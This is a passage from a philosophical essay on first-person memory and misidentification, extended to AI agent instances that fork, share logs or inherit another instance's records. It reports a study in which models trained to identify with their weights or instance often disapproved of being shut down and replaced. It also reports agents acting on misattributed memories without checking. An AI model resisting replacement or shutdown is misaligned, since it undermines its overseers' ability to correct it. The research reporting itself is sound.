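If the thinker is the neural thinker, who "I" refers to depends on who owns the grafted tissue. It may now be Larry's, since it works as part of his brain. It may still be Earl's, since he grew it, particularly if he has only lent it. Or there may be no single right answer, just as it is unclear whether a transplanted heart still belongs to the donor. In that case, "I" does not refer to any one person, and Larry's judgment is defective in some way other than misidentification, which requires mistaking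 one particular person for another.

Salje concludes that memory stays immune to error through misidentification on every reading of "I". Depending on the reading, this is because the memory involves no identification, the judgment is true, or "I" fails to pick anyone out. She does not choose between the roles. People learn to use "I" in a world where the roles never separate, so she thinks the word has no more exact meaning to discover.

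However, her claims about Larry's knowledge are not quite consistent. She says that when "I" refers to Larry, his memory gives him grounds only for a judgment about himself. But she allows that the same memory seems to let him know that *someone* was there when "I" refers to nobody in particular. If it does, then Larry also knows that someone was there when "I" refers to him, and he is wrong only about who it was, which is the error she says he avoids. Her argument still needs Evans's claim that "someone was there" would be only a guess.

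### Reading a log instead of receiving a memory

Salje does not discuss AI, but one can apply her three roles to an instance that reads another's notes. Suppose instance A wrote "I deleted the orders table" in a notes file, and instance B reads this and repeats it to the engineer.

Instance B is the closest thing to the entertainer of the thought, because it has the sentence in its context and is now producing it. The report is therefore false.

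The author is the instance whose history gave the sentence its content. That instance is A, so the report is true. The engineer would still naturally take "I" to mean B and be misled. The same might apply if B composed its own answer after reading A's deletion request, because the content of B's answer would still depend on what A did. If another instance had written the note as a summary of A's work, both A and that instance would be candidates for the author.

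The counterpart of the brain might be the hardware or the weights. The hardware may serve many conversations at once, so it does not belong to any one instance. If A and B run the same model, they share all their weights, whereas Larry has only a few pieces of Earl's brain. Either "I" refers to the shared weights, and the report is true, or it fails to pick out one instance, and the report is defective in the way Larry's judgment might be.

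The comparison is limited because Larry receives part of the tissue that stored Earl's experience, while B receives only text. The two copies in Xu's experiment were more like Earl and Larry, because one used the activations that the other had computed.

Larry and B also differ in what they can know. If the record includes the database's confirmation, B has good grounds for believing that *some* instance deleted the table, whoever "I" refers to. Salje argued that Larry misidentifies no one because he has no such grounds, so that argument does not apply to B.

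### Two branches with one past

If instance A deletes the table at 14:02 and starts instance B as a fork at 14:10, both have identical records of the deletion. Shoemaker's reasoning about Jones, a man who splits into two, implies that A and B cannot both be the instance that deleted the table.

In "Survival and Identity" (1976), David Lewis argued that there was more than one person even before the split. He treated a person as a series of momentary stages connected by memory and character. Two people can share stages, just as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they separate. A pedestrian who crosses the shared stretch crosses both roads, although for practical purposes he crosses only one.

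On this view, A and B are two threads that ran together until the fork at 14:10. The deletion belongs to the part they share, so both can truly say "I did it". This holds only for what happened before the fork. If A had started B at 13:50, the deletion would belong to A's thread alone, and B's claim would be false.

On Robert Nozick's view, the order of events matters less than which branch better continues the original. As Hao and Ho explain it, a later stage is the same self as an earlier one if it is the best continuer. After the fork, A carries on with its work while B receives a new task, so A is probably the better continuer and the only one that can truly say "I did it". One difficulty is that the truth of B's claim would then depend on what has happened to A. If the harness shut A down at 14:10, B might be the best continuer left, but B may have no way of knowing whether A is still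 running.

Parfit thought that what matters in survival is that memories, intentions and character continue in the right way. He thought it mattered much less whether the people who result from a split are the original person. Memories, intentions and character can continue in two people at once, but those people can't both be the original, because one person cannot be two. In *Personal Identity*, he imagined beings who divide regularly and suggested that they could speak of their "past selves" instead of always saying "I". B could therefore tell the engineer that a past self deleted the table, without having to decide whether that past self was B.

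Lewis's view lets B say "I did it", but it implies that two threads were present at 14:02 because of a fork eight minutes later. Parfit's view avoids this implication, but then B can't say "I did it", as anyone who remembered the deletion naturally would. Either way of speaking leaves out something useful to the engineer, whereas "The instance that started me deleted it at 14:02" gives the engineer all the facts and is true on both views.

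Threads can also join, like the roads in Lewis's analogy. Suppose that after the fork B cleans up some test data, A deletes a second table, and the harness then merges their records into one. The resulting instance belongs to both threads, but only A's thread includes the second deletion. In a later postscript to his paper, Lewis argued that a stage shared by two people can only think on behalf of both, so its wishes are about "us". If the merged instance's "I" works like this, "I deleted the second table" can be true only in the weak sense that one of us did.

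### Training a model to have a particular self

In October 2026, Hao and Ho tested whether training can change what a model counts as itself. They took five open-weight models and trained separate versions of each to identify with one of five things: its weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short questions and answers about what it was, what would count as the same self, and when that self would end. Hao and Ho excluded any answer that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment, or made a claim about consciousness.

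They then told each version about another deployment, running as a separate process, with the same parameters, stored memories, context, objective and preferences. They asked it, "Is that deployment you, or a different individual?" They also asked whether it would approve being shut down and replaced, either by that deployment or by an unrelated one, and whether it would approve being copied when the copy had no practical use. The table gives averages over the five models.

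| What the model learned it was | Said the identical deployment was itself | Approved replacement by the identical deployment | Approved replacement by an unrelated one | Approved a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
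| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

The models' answers about identity mostly follow from the definitions they were trained on. Under the definition for weights, anything with the same weights "is you, wherever and however it runs", while under the definition for the instance, another process with the same context is a different individual. The lower figure for the family versions may understate how far they identified with the copy, because many of them answered that both deployments were parts of one self, which Hao and Ho counted as a "no".

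The results on replacement and copying are more informative because the training never mentioned either. A version that identified with its weights usually refused to be replaced by an unrelated system, but accepted an identical one that would keep the same weights in use. These results are averages, and the models differed widely. Without the added training, Gemma-4-31B approved both replacements every time, while gpt-oss-120b usually refused to decide and approved neither when it did decide. Gemma also accounted for nearly all of the untrained models' approval of copying, approving it 69% of the time. The training lowered Gemma's rate to 12% or less but raised the rate in each of the other four models. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, and they measured choices in imagined situations, not actions.

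These scenarios are not a very good test of Parfit's conclusion that continuity matters whether or not it amounts to identity, though Hao and Ho regard them as one. Most of the versions that accepted an identical replacement also tended to say that it was themselves, whereas a follower of Parfit would say that the replacement was somebody else and still prefer it to a stranger. The models without the added training almost always called the copy a different individual, but on average they approved the unrelated replacement more often.

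The identical deployment has the same memories and context, so it is much like a fork at the moment of the split. Hao and Ho did not ask whether the models had done what they remembered. If Lewis is right, a model could call the copy a different individual and also accept, without contradicting itself, that both of them had deleted the table.

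## Whether the thesis fails for agents with shared records

If "I" refers to the instance, as the engineer probably intends, B's report "I deleted the orders table" is false in all four forms of the example, because A deleted it. This error counts against the immunity thesis only if B is wrong only about which instance acted and B's grounds for the report are enough like memory.

### Reading and remembering

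A defender of the thesis can object that B has read a record rather than remembered anything, and that readers can easily be wrong about who wrote what they read. Shoemaker had already distinguished diaries from memory, and neither he nor Evans claimed that "I shouted" is immune when it is based on a diary entry.

Barnett defends the distinction in detail in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* He imagines a detective who works out from clues that Professor Plum is the murderer. When the detective tells the chief of police, his reasons are still the clues, even if he isn't thinking of them. The chief's only reason is that the detective says so. Years later, the detective has forgotten the case and finds his conclusion in an old diary. Barnett argues that he is now in the chief's position. He forms a new belief, and his reason for it is the diary entry.

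Suppose a diary contains two conclusions, one its owner reached for good reasons and one he reached for bad reasons. If he has forgotten everything and reads only the conclusions, he has no reason to trust one more than the other, so he is equally justified in believing both. Ordinary memory is different, because someone who still has his bad reasons can see that they are bad and give up the belief.

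By this standard, some of an agent's records are closer to memory than others. If B inherits A's full history, B's context may include the query that led A to think the table was unused, in which case B can notice that the query was a poor reason to delete the table. A signed log entry or a summary, like the diary, gives only the conclusion. Google's recast report also leaves out A's reasoning.

Barnett accepts that a notebook could count as memory if it were part of someone's mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that it could be. Their example is Otto, who has chronic memory loss and writes everything down. They hold that Otto believes the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street even before he looks up the address. Barnett doubts this, but thinks that if it is true, Otto's belief is justified in the way a memory is. In *Is external memory memory?* (2012), Kourken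 Michaelian lists the four conditions that Clark and Chalmers set for such a resource:

1. The agent has constant access to it.
2. The information in it is directly available.
3. The agent automatically endorses what it retrieves.
4. The information is there because the agent endorsed it in the past.

An inherited history meets the first two conditions well, and better than a memory file does, because the model processes the history for every output and never has to look it up. *Is this machine playing?* (2026), for example, describes an agent that keeps its memories of past events in a file. After each reset, the agent's instructions contain only a one-line summary of each event, and it has to use a tool to read the rest.

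The fourth condition is the awkward one because A endorsed the inherited record and B did not. A defender of the thesis could use this difference to deny that the record is B's memory. But then the immunity would come from a rule about what counts as B's memory. Shoemaker made a similar complaint about the human case, where the immunity might come from a rule about the word "remember". One could drop the rule and ask whether the immunity holds for records that are like memory in every other way.

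Meeting the other conditions doesn't prove much either. Michaelian argues that most of the four are not true even of biological memory, given what psychologists know about forgetting and how people monitor their own memories. He adds that more realistic conditions would still leave out what memory is for. *Extended mind and artifactual autobiographical memory* proposes a different standard based on how far a person depends on an object to remember an experience. When the dependence is strong, the person reconstructs the memory by combining information in the brain with information in the object. An agent depends completely on its record, but its weights contain no information about this particular deletion to combine with the record.

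Philosophers also disagree about what memory preserves. Tyler Burge holds that memory carries a past judgment forward along with its justification. He also holds that people may accept what either memory or testimony presents as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason not to. If he is right, it matters less whether B remembers or reads. Matthen, in *Is Memory Preservation?*, agrees that people can rely on a memory without first arguing that their memory is reliable, but he denies that memory stores finished beliefs. He gives the example of someone who, while away from Vancouver, believes that Rob Feenie is the chef at the restaurant Lumière. When a friend reports that the restaurant has a new chef, the belief becomes "Feenie used to be the chef." The person has forgotten nothing, and Matthen argues that they kept a trace from which they can construct "is" or "used to be", depending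 on what else they believe.

The word "I" needs the same kind of adjustment when a sentence passes from A to B. To preserve what A meant by "I deleted the orders table", someone has to change "I" to "A", which requires knowing who wrote the sentence. Google's harness makes this change when it recasts A's messages. An unsigned note that reaches B word for word doesn't preserve what A meant.

An inherited deletion request doesn't have this problem, because it is only a command and contains no "I". *Further thoughts on memory* accepts the objection that first-person memories copied when someone splits in two are not quasi-memories, because they are no longer true. The lack of an "I" helps with this objection. The unsigned note becomes false if B takes its "I" to mean B. But the request and the database's confirmation are as accurate in B's context as in A's, and the false "I" appears only in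 B's report.

Burge rejected quasi-memory. According to *Perdurance and Personhood* (Knowles, 2013), Burge argued that someone can preserve a first-person state only if they have a true first-person memory. In *Careers and quareers* (2009), Shoemaker replied with creatures that split like amoebas at the age of 21, after which only one offshoot may survive. He held that justification passes to the survivor, often through quasi-memories that are not memories. A fork is similar, except that both offshoots keep running. B may therefore inherit A's justification for believing that the deletion happened, but because A is still running, it matters more which of them says "I".

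The inherited history is therefore the closest of the four forms to memory, followed by the unsigned note, which an agent may have written for its own later use. A receives its own past as the same text that B receives. If B is only reading when it processes the deletion request, then so is A, and A's true report "I deleted the table" doesn't rest on memory either. A defender who insists that reading is never remembering can therefore keep the thesis about people, but must accept that agents have no memories of their actions to which it could apply.

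### The results of the tests

The table shows whether B's false report is a misidentification under each test. The version of the background test used here includes Morgan's requirement that B's original grounds support "someone deleted it".

| Form of record | Identity among the grounds | Identity in the background | Wh-misidentification | Independent knowledge | Close enough to memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
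| Signed entry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recast report | Yes, if B takes itself for agent_A | Yes, if A's word is good | Yes, if A's word is good | Yes, if A's word is good | No |
| Unsigned summary | Yes, if B reasons that it wrote the summary | Yes, if B has reason to trust it whoever wrote it | Yes, if B has reason to trust it whoever wrote it | Yes, if B has reason to trust it whoever wrote it | Arguably |
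| Inherited message | Only if the role tag is a premise | Yes | Yes | Yes | The closest |

The recast report names A, so B can misidentify who deleted the table only by taking itself for agent_A or by losing track of the name. In the first case, B has a false belief about identity, like a man who reads a letter about his brother and thinks it is about himself. In the second, B has misread the report. Either way, B's only evidence that someone deleted the table is A's claim to have done it, so B knows that someone deleted it only if A's claim is reliable.

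If B would trust the unsigned summary whichever instance had written it, B has good grounds for believing that its author deleted the table, and is wrong only about who the author was. But if B trusts the summary only because it takes it to be its own, B has no reason to believe any of it after learning that it isn't. The file in *Is this machine playing?* encourages this second kind of trust, because its header advises the agent to write for its "future self reading this file". If another instance reads the file, the reader is not the writer's future self.

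### "Instance 7 did it"

The signed entry gives the clearest result, and a well-known example from Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) shows why. Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he rearranged the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe, "I am making a mess."

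A name cannot replace "I" in this explanation. If Perry had come to believe that John Perry was making a mess, he would have had no reason to look in his own cart unless he also believed that he was John Perry. Believing that de Gaulle was making a mess, and that he himself was de Gaulle, would have explained his behaviour just as well.

Suppose the harness numbers its instances, and A is instance 7 and B is instance 8. The log entry reads, "14:02, instance 7: deleted the orders table." B can accept this without learning anything about itself. To conclude "I deleted it", B also has to accept "I am instance 7", which is false. Wright calls this the "Basic Case" of misidentification, in which someone correctly believes that one thing is F and mistakes another thing for it. All the tests agree about this case, but it doesn't count against Shoemaker or Evans, because neither thought a judgment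 immune if it rests on an explicit identification.

More log entries would not help B find out which instance it is. Perry imagines two lost campers who believe every sentence in the same guidebook but disagree about where they are. In the same way, two forks could accept every entry in a shared log and still disagree about which of them is instance 7.

An instance usually gets its number from the harness. According to Lin, Google's harness puts the agent's identity into the context each time it calls the model. If A's context begins with "You are instance 7" and B is forked from A with an exact copy of that context, B will reason correctly from the false premise that it is instance 7, unless the harness adds a correction.

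Agents can also fail at this kind of identification when the evidence is available to them. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) tested whether agents that process images and control a body could tell which of several reflected bodies was theirs, which they could do by, for example, moving and seeing which reflection moved too. The stronger agents sometimes succeeded, but agents often looked in the mirror without working out which reflection they controlled. Even agents that correctly stated their own colour did not always act correctly afterwards.

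An instance could do something similar with a log by writing a harmless entry and checking which number the harness puts on it. This would work only if the harness numbers the entries itself, rather than letting each instance sign with the number it believes it has.

### Whether a role tag is a premise

An inherited message doesn't name the instance that wrote it. Suppose B's context contains the deletion request under the same tag as B's own messages, and B says, "I deleted it." If B reasoned that the assistant messages are its own and that one of them deleted the table, its judgment rests on a false identity belief, as it does with the signed entry. If the tag merely caused B to say "I", B's grounds included no identity belief, and by Evans's test there is no misidentification.

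Morgan's rough test for whether something is among a person's grounds is whether it figured in their conscious reasoning or they would appeal to it if challenged. A cause of a belief can fail both parts of this test. The detective's clues are among the causes of the chief's belief about Plum, but the chief doesn't know what they are and could not give them as his reasons.

In some models the tag does seem to be only a cause. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B could say who wrote a message without first reasoning in writing, and editing its self-index removed its claim of authorship without changing the text in its context. These findings don't completely rule out the model using an unwritten premise. Other models, including gpt-oss-120b, recognised their own messages only after reasoning in writing, where the tag could appear as an explicit step.

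Asking B how it knows would not settle the matter. B might answer, "The request is under the assistant role," but Wright warns that people pressed for reasons may come up with some they had not relied on. B might also rely on a tag that it could not cite. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) similarly argues that a language model can contain information about its own errors, and sometimes use it, without being able to draw on it when assessing itself.

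People don't usually reason their way to owning a memory either. Klein and Nichols quote the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who wrote that we know our past identity "immediately, and not by reasoning". The case of their patient R.B. suggests that the feeling of ownership can be missing while the rest of a memory remains. A role tag may do for an agent roughly what this feeling does for a person. Li and colleagues point out that nearly all animals mark the signals they generate themselves, so that a singing cricket responds less to its own chirps. The important difference is that the cricket's mark comes from its own singing, whereas the harness tags an agent's record and can put the same tag on someone else's.

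The tag is probably a cause when a model answers immediately and sometimes a premise when it reasons first. This distinction affects only one column of the table. Even if the tag is merely a cause, B could not keep saying "I deleted it" while seriously doubting that the earlier assistant messages were its own, so the identity is at least a background presupposition.

### When "someone did it" is more than a guess

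Evans has another reply. If the deletion just appears to B to be part of its own past, "some instance deleted it" may be only an unsupported guess, like Larry's "someone was there". B would then have made an ordinary mistake about itself, without misidentifying anyone.

Suppose that five instances share a log, and each writes 20 unsigned entries such as "I restarted the server." Of the 100 entries, 95 accurately describe different actions, and five describe things that nobody did. The mistakes are spread evenly, so each instance wrote 19 accurate entries. One of the instances, B, then reads an entry drawn at random. "Some instance did this" is right 95% of the time, but "I did this" is right only 19% of the time. In the other 76% of cases where the entry is accurate, B would be right that someone did it and wrong only about who.

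Better record-keeping would not solve the problem. Even if all 100 entries were accurate, "I did this" would be right only 20% of the time. An agent with its own log would be right 95% of the time, both about what was done and about who did it.

Now suppose the engineer convinces B that it did not do what the entry describes. Of the 81 entries describing things B didn't do, 76 report what another instance did, so "another instance did it" is right about 94% of the time. But if B thinks it wrote the whole log, it can't rely on this figure. It would believe that the only entries describing things it didn't do are the five mistakes, so it should conclude that nobody did what this entry describes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something similar in the AI Village when it decided that Davis's comment did not exist.

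According to Morgan, falling back on "someone did it" can be reliable without being reasonable from the person's own point of view. If B doesn't know about the other instances, falling back on that claim is reliable but not reasonable, so Evans's phrase still fits. If B knows how the log works, it is both reliable and reasonable.

The calculation also works for other logs. Let $a$ be the share of entries that are accurate, and $s$ the share that B wrote, and suppose that every instance is equally accurate. If B learns that it did not do what an entry describes, the chance that another instance did it is

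$$\frac{a(1-s)}{1-as}$$

| Share of the log that B wrote | 95% of entries accurate | 99.9% of entries accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 66% | 99% |
| 99% | 16% | 91% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Evans is right about the bottom row. Ordinary people's memories come only from their own lives, so someone who learns that he never did what he seems to remember doing has no reason to think anyone else did it. Shoemaker's patients are in the higher rows, because their memories come from many donors. An agent's position depends on how much of its record came from other instances and how accurate that record is.

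The right-hand column shows why the inherited message is such a clear case. The database's confirmation makes it almost certain that a deletion happened, whoever requested it. Even if B wrote nearly all of its record, it can still reasonably say "some instance deleted the table" after learning that it did not do so itself. B doesn't need to know in advance that it has inherited messages, because the confirmation is evidence of the deletion either way.

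If B knows the figures for the shared log, it should stop claiming entries, because "I did this" has only a 19% chance of being true. It can still make a reasonable mistake if it has further evidence. Suppose B wrote 18 of the 20 entries about test data and draws one of them. If 95% of them are accurate, "I did this" is right about 86% of the time. In just under 10% of cases, another instance did what the entry describes, and B is wrong only about who did it. This is close to the mistake that Shoemaker's informed patient makes about a donor's memory.

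A follower of Evans could reply, as with the patient, that B's judgment now rests partly on what B knows about the log. But a well-informed agent would judge on these grounds, so B's judgment is still not immune.

Morgan's comparison with pain still limits what the figures can show. A man might often mistake an itch for a pain. He might also know that in 95 out of 100 cases one of five people is in pain, and that in 19 of those 95 he is the one. He could then still conclude that someone is in pain, just as B can still conclude that some instance did it. If these percentages were enough to show that memory is open to misidentification, they would show the same about introspection. They therefore don't support the common view that human memory is less immune than knowledge of one's own pain.

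However, the comparison doesn't fully fit the inherited message, because the man with the itch is wrong about what he feels, while B is right about the command and its result and goes wrong only because of the tag. One part of B's grounds supports "someone deleted it", and another part makes the deletion look like B's own. The gardener who smelled a skunk and picked out the wrong animal by sight had grounds that divide in a similar way. Morgan accepts that one legitimate notion of wh-misidentification might require such divided grounds, but says that the grounds of memory do not divide in this way.

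The immunity thesis therefore fails for B if it covers any record from which an agent knows its own past in the way people know theirs from memory. A narrower thesis about human memory can still be true, because B's record contains evidence of what happened and separate evidence of who did it, and a human memory may not.

### What signatures and recast messages restore

B's false report still gives the engineer useful evidence that someone deleted the table. Šekrst argues that a machine's self-report is evidence for what it says only if the report is about that machine and depends on the state it reports. B's report is about B but depends on what A did. To improve such reports, a designer has to make the use of "I" depend on which instance acted.

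Signatures can make misidentification rare. Suppose that the harness puts the right number on 99% of entries, that B is right about its own number 99% of the time, and that these mistakes are independent. If B claims only entries signed with the number it believes is its own, and 95% of entries are accurate, "I did this" is true about 93% of the time. (This ignores the rare cases in which two mistakes cancel out.) The rate of misidentification falls from 76% in the unsigned log to about 2%.

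But signatures do not make these judgments immune. They take B further from immunity in Evans's sense, because every claim now rests on a belief of the form "I am instance 8", which can be false. The agent is much more reliable, but its remaining mistakes about who acted are ordinary misidentifications.

Reliability also depends on what the signatures record. *MemMachine* (2026) describes a memory system that stores each exchange with its time, participants and session identifier. An engineer could use the identifier to tell two instances apart, as long as they never share a session.

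A model that writes the attributions can also get them wrong. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports a case in which an assistant made a suggestion and the user, instead of accepting it, asked when their passport expired. The memory software stored the suggestion as the user's preference. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four agents tested followed this supposed preference without checking. In another case, all four had the complete conversation but still sent a report without asking for confirmation, so having the right information in context does not ensure that an agent uses it.

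Recast messages put other agents' actions outside the assistant role. If the harness always does this, only B's own actions remain under the assistant tag, so B can say "I did it" without first working out which instance it is. This is closer to human memory than a signature is, and B's reports in such a system may be de facto immune.

De facto immunity is a weak status, though. Morgan compares it to the Moon's immunity from the spread of Covid-19, which means only that an outbreak there would require circumstances very different from the actual ones. For an agent, a much smaller change may be enough to cause misidentification. A developer could change one setting, two agents could run under the same name, or a summary could drop the words "agent_A said".

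No format could make the immunity logical, because any context that correctly leads one instance to say "I deleted the table" could also be given to another instance of the same model that did not delete it. That instance would be just as likely to say "I deleted the table".
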